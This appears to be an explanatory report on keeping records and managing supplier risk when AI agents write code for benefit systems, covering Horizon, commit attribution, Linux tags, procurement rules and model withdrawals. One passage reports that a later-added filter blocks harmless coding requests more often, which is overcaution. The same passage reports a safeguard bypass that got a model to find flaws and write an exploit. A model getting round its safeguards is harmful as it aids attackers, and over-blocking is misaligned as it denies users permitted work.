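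Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) quotes his finding that senior people at the Post Office knew the original system had bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

The findings about records are the most relevant to a benefit agency. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that the original system was not robust and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied. An entry in the accounts therefore did not prove that the subpostmaster had made it. Fujitsu held a more detailed audit log, but the Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had often prosecuted without obtaining it.

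The law made the problem of missing records worse. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all the evidence. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked whether the presumption should change. A claimant who disputes a benefit decision is in a similar position, because only the agency has the code, the logs and the list of known defects, which in Florida had more than 700 open entries.

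Reconstructing the facts afterwards is slow and expensive. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) heard 298 witnesses over 226 days and disclosed 274,604 documents to the parties.

### What to keep

Most software teams already keep their code in Git, which stores every saved change, called a commit, with its author, date and message. Each commit gets a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents and the commits before it, so altering an old commit changes the hash of every later one. But Git accepts whatever author name the user's computer supplies, so when an AI agent works under a programmer's account, its commits carry the programmer's name unless the tool adds its own.

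The agency can put the missing facts in the message. For the warehouse worker's claim, a useful one might be:

```text
Raise minimum earnings to $4,800

Law: Benefits Act s. 12(3), in force 1 July
Reading: a claim begins on the day of filing (legal memo 118)
Written by: coding agent, with model name and version
Session log: 0611-04
Requested by: A. Ortiz
Approved by: P. Shah
```

The "Reading" line helps the claimant most, because somebody has to settle the question before the code goes live. If the agency learns in 2031 that one model often truncated where it should have rounded, staff can use the recorded model version to find everything that model wrote instead of rechecking all changes from those years.

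The session log holds the prompts, the files the agent read, the commands it ran and the drafts it discarded. It may contain claimants' details or passwords, so the agency has to protect it as carefully as the claims.

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, with their versions and suppliers. If somebody finds a flaw in a date-handling library, the agency can search its lists and find out within minutes which systems contain the library and which past decisions the flaw might have affected. The list does not cover who wrote the agency's own code or whether a benefit formula is right.

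Signed builds link the code to the program that ran. A build server builds a program from a particular commit, calculates the program's hash and signs a statement linking that hash to the commit. Years later, an auditor can recalculate the hash of the archived program and compare it with the signed one. If the build is also reproducible, meaning that the same code and tools always give an identical file, the auditor can rebuild the program instead of trusting the server. Without such a link, the agency can show a court only the code it believes was running.

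Finally, the agency can attach tests to each clause of the law. Here are three for the new minimum, on the reading that a claim begins on the day of filing:

| Filed | First payable week | Past earnings | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June | 5 July | $4,500 | Qualifies |
| 1 July | 5 July | $4,500 | Refused |
| 1 July | 5 July | $4,800 | Qualifies |

The first test would have stopped the wrong refusal. An agent can draft hundreds of such cases in an afternoon, but an official has to approve the last column. A list of the clauses that had no tests would also have shown Michigan which pandemic rules it had not programmed.

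### Why the prompt is not enough

An agency cannot treat the prompt as the source and regenerate the code from it, because a language model may not give the same output every time, as a compiler can be set up to do.

A model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it calculates probabilities for the possible next tokens and usually picks among them at random. Even with the randomness switched off, the same prompt can produce different code, because computers round every sum and the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server groups requests differently from moment to moment, which changes the order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change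 too.

Small chances add up over a long program. Suppose the model has a 99.9% chance of repeating its choice at each token, and a function is 2,000 tokens long. The chance of getting exactly the same function again is

0.999^2000 ≈ 13.5%

At 5,000 tokens, the chance of generating the same code again is below 1%. Different code can still do the same thing, but somebody would have to test that. An agent's work varies even more, because it depends on the files, test results and tool versions it found that day. The model may also be unavailable by the time of an appeal.

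The agency should keep the code that ran, in a form it can run again, along with the tests. An investigator in 2050 can then enter the warehouse worker's figures and reproduce the refusal. The prompt helps explain why the program contains the mistake, but if the agency can store only the code or the prompt, it should store the code.

### How often people record AI's part

Open-source projects give the best evidence of what happens when recording is left to individuals. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 AI policies by hand and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 48.8% require contributors to disclose it. The policies have no common format. Among those that say where to disclose it, 64.7% name the pull request description and 26.7% name the commit message. This matters over thirty years because the commit message is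 kept with the code, while the description usually stays on the hosting website.

Many projects now keep a file of instructions for coding agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found that, among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting AI and 3.5% require it. These figures are rough because an AI model labelled the files, and its choice of topics often differed from the human reviewer's.

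Projects that ask contributors to disclose AI use don't get many disclosures. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked at eight mainstream scientific projects, all of which ask. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 included a disclosure. The median was 0.43% across 11 quantum-computing projects, only three of which ask. In one project, half of the year's commits carried a disclosure, but a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

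If a commit doesn't record that an AI agent wrote it, nobody can reliably work that out afterwards. For *Agent or Human?* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, hid the agents' signatures and trained software to identify the agents' commits. Only a third of the commits that the best detector flagged were known to be by agents (a precision of 0.332). The true figure may be somewhat higher, since some of the commits labelled human were probably unsigned AI work. The detectors relied mostly on the length of the message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words and a typical human one had 10, but any programmer can remove that clue by shortening the message. The researchers conclude that tools should record attribution when the commit is made.

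### The Linux kernel's abandoned tag

The Linux kernel project, whose code runs much of the world's infrastructure, tried a detailed rule and gave it up within a year. From Linux 7.0, released in April 2026, the project asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the AI tool and model version. Corbet (2026), who looks after the kernel's documentation, recalled on the developers' mailing list that the line was meant to help developers find the affected commits if a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or if a model turned out to favour some kind of security flaw. He would not guess whether it would ever prove useful for either purpose.

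In the first test version of Linux 7.2, 706 commits had the line, about 5% of the total. Some developers objected that it gave AI companies free advertising, and at least one maintainer deleted the lines before accepting patches. Over the summer the kernel project shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", which removed the information that both of Corbet's reasons depended on. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 had the shorter tag by its seventh test version, though people believed that far more were made with AI. In October the developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping the requirement because many contributors didn't know about it and others ignored it.

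By early November, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer had an attribution section. Agents still may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a person certifies the right to submit the code and takes full responsibility for it. According to an LWN report quoted in *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on the personal blog LPAR, maintainers still want to know how a patch was made but would rather read this in the cover letter than in the permanent history. The post objects that if the kernel gets worse, nobody will be able to tell whether AI code was to blame.

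Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argues that developers need to understand their code and that their choice of tools doesn't matter. For a court deciding one claim, he is mostly right. A wrongly refused claim is wrong no matter who or what wrote the program, and the name of a person responsible for the change is more useful to the court than a model number. The reason to record the model is to help people search thousands of changes after someone discovers a pattern of errors.

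An agency is also better placed than the kernel project to get complete records. The kernel project accepts patches from thousands of contributors whose machines it doesn't control. An agency chooses its staff's tools and can configure those tools to write the record automatically. It can also refuse to release a change that has no record.

### What the law requires

In September 2022, the US Office of Management and Budget began requiring federal agencies to get signed statements from software suppliers that they followed secure development practices. It withdrew that requirement in January 2026 and now lets each agency decide what to ask for, including whether to ask for a bill of materials. The practices come from NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* (2022), which is guidance that advises keeping provenance data for the components of every release. Neither the federal policy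 nor the framework binds the states' unemployment systems.

The European Union is moving the other way with its Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to draw up a bill of materials covering at least the components their product uses directly, and keep technical documentation for ten years or the product's support period, whichever is longer. The Act covers products that companies put on the market, so it doesn't apply to a benefit system that an agency writes for itself. Even if it did, the ten-year minimum would cover only a third of such a system's life.

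The UK's *Software Security Code of Practice* (May 2025) is voluntary. The government expects its departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

Data protection law comes closest to addressing the warehouse worker's problem. Under UK rules in force since 5 February 2026, people subject to a significant, fully automated decision can ask for information about it, contest it and have a person review it. In the EU, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An agency would struggle to give that explanation if it had lost track of which version of its software was used to decide a claim.

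None of these rules requires an agency to record which code AI wrote, name the model or keep the prompts. An agency that wants those records from a supplier has to write a contract that requires the supplier to provide them and to keep them for as long as claimants can appeal or officials may need to recalculate old claims.

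## What happens when a model or supplier is withdrawn

A benefit system may run for fifty years, but the AI model that helps maintain it will probably be withdrawn within two or three. Developers shut down old models to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar schedule from OpenAI list the shutdown dates. The ages below are counted from the version date in each model's name.

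| Model | Version date | Shutdown | Age at shutdown | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months | 6 months |
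| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |

The youngest system on GAO's list of legacy systems is 23 years old. An agency that changed models every 15 months would use 24 of them in 30 years.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, though it gave only three months for GPT-4o. Neither company's notice period depends on customers' deadlines. For example, OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 three weeks before 1 January 2027, when most states must start checking whether Medicaid claimants work.

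### What stops and what keeps running

Code that a model has already written keeps running after the model is withdrawn. If an agent wrote last year's change to the maximum weekly benefit, claimants still get the right payment, but the agency's staff can no longer make the next change in the way they are used to. The agency is worse off if the benefit system itself calls the model, for example to sort claimants' letters, because Anthropic returns an error for any request to a retired model.

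Moving to the replacement can also change how the tool behaves. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that a newer model can write more secure code overall but be worse at avoiding particular flaws. Smaller technical changes also cause trouble. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the settings that let programmers limit the randomness of a model's answers, so programs that still use them with the newest version of its interface get an error.

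Agencies may also lose what they have built around a model. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its service for storing reusable prompts, its Agent Builder and its tool for testing models. An agency that kept its prompts and tests there had about six months to move them. A fine-tuned model, meaning one the agency has trained further on its own examples, shuts down along with the model it is based on. Keeping prompts, agent instructions and tests in the agency's own code repository avoids most of these problems.

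In 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, arranged access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a dollar or less per agency. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, who thinks the real problem is "behavioral" lock-in, where staff arrange months of work around a tool and then don't want to switch. She wrote that agencies will lose their current leverage when the deals come up for renewal.

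GSA has since moved its OpenAI deal to consumption-based access. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that agencies now pay for Claude by the amount of text it processes, at a 40% discount. Agents read a great deal of code before they change any, so this pricing will affect agencies with large old systems most.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

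On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, which it had released three days earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says its other models were not affected.

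Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a finding by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says that several older models could do the same and that the finding did not justify a recall. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but its customers would have lost the model without warning whether or not the recall was justified.

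According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, which the Commerce Secretary confirmed. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, but customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer.

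Fable 5 was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter to block the technique in the Amazon report, but the filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic tells the user and passes the blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. An agency checking its own login page for flaws might therefore get a weaker model's answer to a question that Fable 5 would have handled on 11 June.

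Suppose a state agency was making an emergency change because Congress had created a new benefit. On 10 June the agency set Fable 5 to work on the 40 programs involved, and by Friday evening Fable 5 had finished 25 of them.

Staff could select Opus 4.8 in the same tool on Monday and carry on, but its code may conflict with the code Fable 5 wrote. If the law doesn't settle when a claim "begins", as in the warehouse worker's case, Fable 5's code may have followed one reading and Opus 4.8's may follow the other. The website would then accept people whom the payment run refuses, and each half would still pass its own tests. Unless an official has already decided the point in writing, staff have to review the 25 finished programs before the new model works on the rest.

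With 20,000 new claims a week, as in the earlier example of a new programme, waiting 19 days for Fable 5 would add about 54,000 people to the queue, compared with about 6,000 for a switch that takes two days.

The real withdrawal was a mild test, because hardly anyone could have depended on a three-day-old model and a good substitute was still available. A prudent agency would not have used such a new model for a payment change.

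### When a whole supplier goes

Earlier in 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its conditions on military use of Claude, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using its technology immediately, PBS reported. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that about 100 Treasury engineers who had been using Anthropic's products for coding moved to OpenAI's and Google's tools. A spokesman said the migration had "proceeded easily".

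Replacing Claude in chatbots was more awkward. The State Department's chatbot could run on several companies' models, but TechRadar reported that switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the older GPT-4.1 left it with information only up to May 2024. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027, so the department will have to switch models again. NASA had two chatbots with no clear substitute. Its inventory listed both as using Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic had already retired from its own service in October 2025.

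The Treasury spoke within days of the order and had little reason to admit to problems, but its account is plausible because the code stays in the department's files and any company's agent can read it. That is a good argument for using AI to write the payment program without having the program itself use AI when it runs.

The Department of Health and Human Services asked its divisions to list what depended on Claude and what could replace it, but only after the ban. A state agency could make that list now. Once a year, its staff could also complete one small change with a second supplier's agent and another without AI. The exercise without AI matters most if an order covers several suppliers at once, and a team in which few people still understand the program would do badly at it.

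### What a contract can secure

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) reviewed 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies. None was for a coding tool, and GAO did not choose them to be representative, but a state would face the same difficulties when buying coding agents or software built with them.

Data rights were one difficulty for agencies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool that assessed storm damage from aerial images, then found it could not share the results with state partners because it had not obtained the rights when it signed the contract. Officials on a military imaging programme held a two-day meeting on data rights with their lawyers and still wanted more training.

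The Department of Veterans Affairs had too few technical experts, so it struggled to decide how to compare bidders when it was buying AI to help assess benefit claims.

Prices were hard to predict. One supplier asked the Army for about $300,000 per vehicle per year to license targeting software, or more than $500 million a year in total, and the Army refused.

Officials at Veterans Affairs also told GAO that a conventional federal contract can take two years to award, while Claude Opus 4.1 was released and withdrawn within one. A contract that names a particular model may be out of date before anyone signs it, so it makes more sense to specify the work and the tests a model must pass. Agencies have also closed three of the 13 projects. GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what they had learned from buying AI, and all four agreed to start doing so.

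GSA has tried to write some of these lessons into a standard clause. Its June 2026 draft required 30 days' notice before a supplier discontinued or replaced a language model, a period when the agency could use both the old and new models, and export of data in open formats. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the government would own the model's inputs and outputs and any custom developments, while the supplier kept the model itself. An earlier draft had set the overlap at 30 days for a major new version and 15 for a minor one, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Thirty days is enough to try a new coding agent on old tasks, but not to see how it handles a year of benefit changes.

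GSA's final version took effect on 19 October 2026, with some of the changes industry asked for (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). It still combines notice with access to the successor and tests run by the buyer (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). GSA adopted it as a temporary departure from the normal regulations and plans formal rulemaking later.

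The clause has two large gaps for a benefit system. It governs GSA's federal contracts, so a state has to negotiate its own terms. The June draft also exempted contracts in which the language model was incidental to what the government was buying. If an agency hires a firm to build a claims system and the firm's programmers use Claude to write it, the firm could argue that the exemption applies. Letson and colleagues expect disputes over what counts as incidental.

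No contract would have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June. The draft reflected this limit, as it called only for immediate notice of an emergency change and an explanation of what could be done about it.

Contracts are more useful for securing what the agency needs to carry on with another supplier. For software written with agents, that means the source code, the tests, the scripts that build and install the program, the instructions given to the agents and the written decisions about the law. Owning these is not enough if they are out of date, as Florida's design documents for CONNECT were. To check that the package is complete before making the final payment, an agency could ask a different team, using a different AI tool, to build the system from it and make one small change.

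### Keeping a model on the agency's own machines

The surest way to keep a model is to hold a copy. An agency that downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's permission for as long as it has suitable computers. The developer can't retire that copy or change its behaviour with an update, and confidential code stays on the agency's premises.

The loss in quality may be tolerable. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has published the weights of its main models, and its V4.1 Flash did about as well on Vals AI's COBOL translations as models costing some fifty times more. But many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which is a problem for federal buyers. GSA's June draft barred companies under the direction or control of an adversary government from developing the core of a model, which would probably exclude some of these models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully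 calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

The draft also passed duties down from the main contractor to a model's developer. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called these unworkable for open-weight models. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may have no contract with its users and no reason to sign one. These rules would not bind states, but a contractor that works for state and federal agencies might prefer to use the same models for both.

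A downloaded model also becomes outdated. One saved in 2026 will not have been trained on a library released in 2035, and by then it will need old hardware, or staff who can adapt it to new hardware. An agency that kept it for thirty years would have one more legacy system to maintain. It is better to treat the copy as an emergency tool, replace it every year or two, and make sure it can complete the kinds of changes the agency usually makes.

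### Keeping the specification and regenerating the code

A more ambitious remedy is specification-driven development, in which the agency treats the specification, rather than the code, as the master copy and uses AI to generate the code from it. When a model is withdrawn, the agency gives the same specification to its replacement.

Alenezi describes three levels of specification-driven development, taken from earlier work by Piskala. In "spec-first" development, people write the specification before the code and may then let it lapse. In "spec-anchored" development, they update the two together. In "spec-as-source" development, people edit only the specification, and AI regenerates the code whenever the specification changes. Generated code must pass automatic checks against the specification, and the agency discards any that fails, so it matters less which model wrote it.

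A specification is attractive for a public system because it can outlast both the programming language and the supplier. Benefits staff could read a well-written one more easily than Java. It also records the reasons for the code, which Alenezi argues people otherwise never write down when they build software by chatting with an AI.

The evidence for Alenezi's argument is limited. Alenezi ran no experiments and relies on 44 existing sources, only two of them company case studies. The main results are the 73% fall in security defects and a halving of the time taken to bring a product to market. An agency can't tell from either figure whether a different model, used five years later, would produce a system that pays each person the same amount as before.

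It probably wouldn't, unless the specification settled every detail. If the specification gives only the benefit formula, one model may truncate the result and the next may round it, which in the earlier example changed half a million payments a week by a cent. Suppose a specification leaves 20 such choices open, and a new model makes the same choice as the old one nine times in ten. The chance that the two programs agree on all 20 is

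0.9^20 ≈ 12%

A specification could in principle close every gap, but one that determines payments to the cent for each kind of claimant approaches the program itself in length and difficulty. Agents also don't reliably follow even complete instructions. In SlopCodeBench, where agents work from written specifications, the best model passed every hidden test at about one in six checkpoints.

The automatic checks help less than they seem to, because in this method the AI derives both the code and the tests from the specification. If the specification omits a 1987 amendment that still covers 300 people, the code and the tests will omit it too, and every test will pass. Staff would find the mistake by running the new program alongside the old one on real claims, so each regeneration of the payment code is a migration that needs the same final checking as the move off COBOL. An agency that regenerated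 its system for each new model, every 15 months, and ran the old and new versions together for a year to cover the annual jobs would be running two systems for 12 of every 15 months.

The middle level, in which staff keep the specification and the code consistent, is the most sensible for a benefit system. The specification helps a new supplier or model to understand the system, while the tested code keeps making the payments. An agency could still regenerate small parts where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. The program that prints claimants' letters would be a good first trial, since staff can compare every new letter with the old version before posting any.
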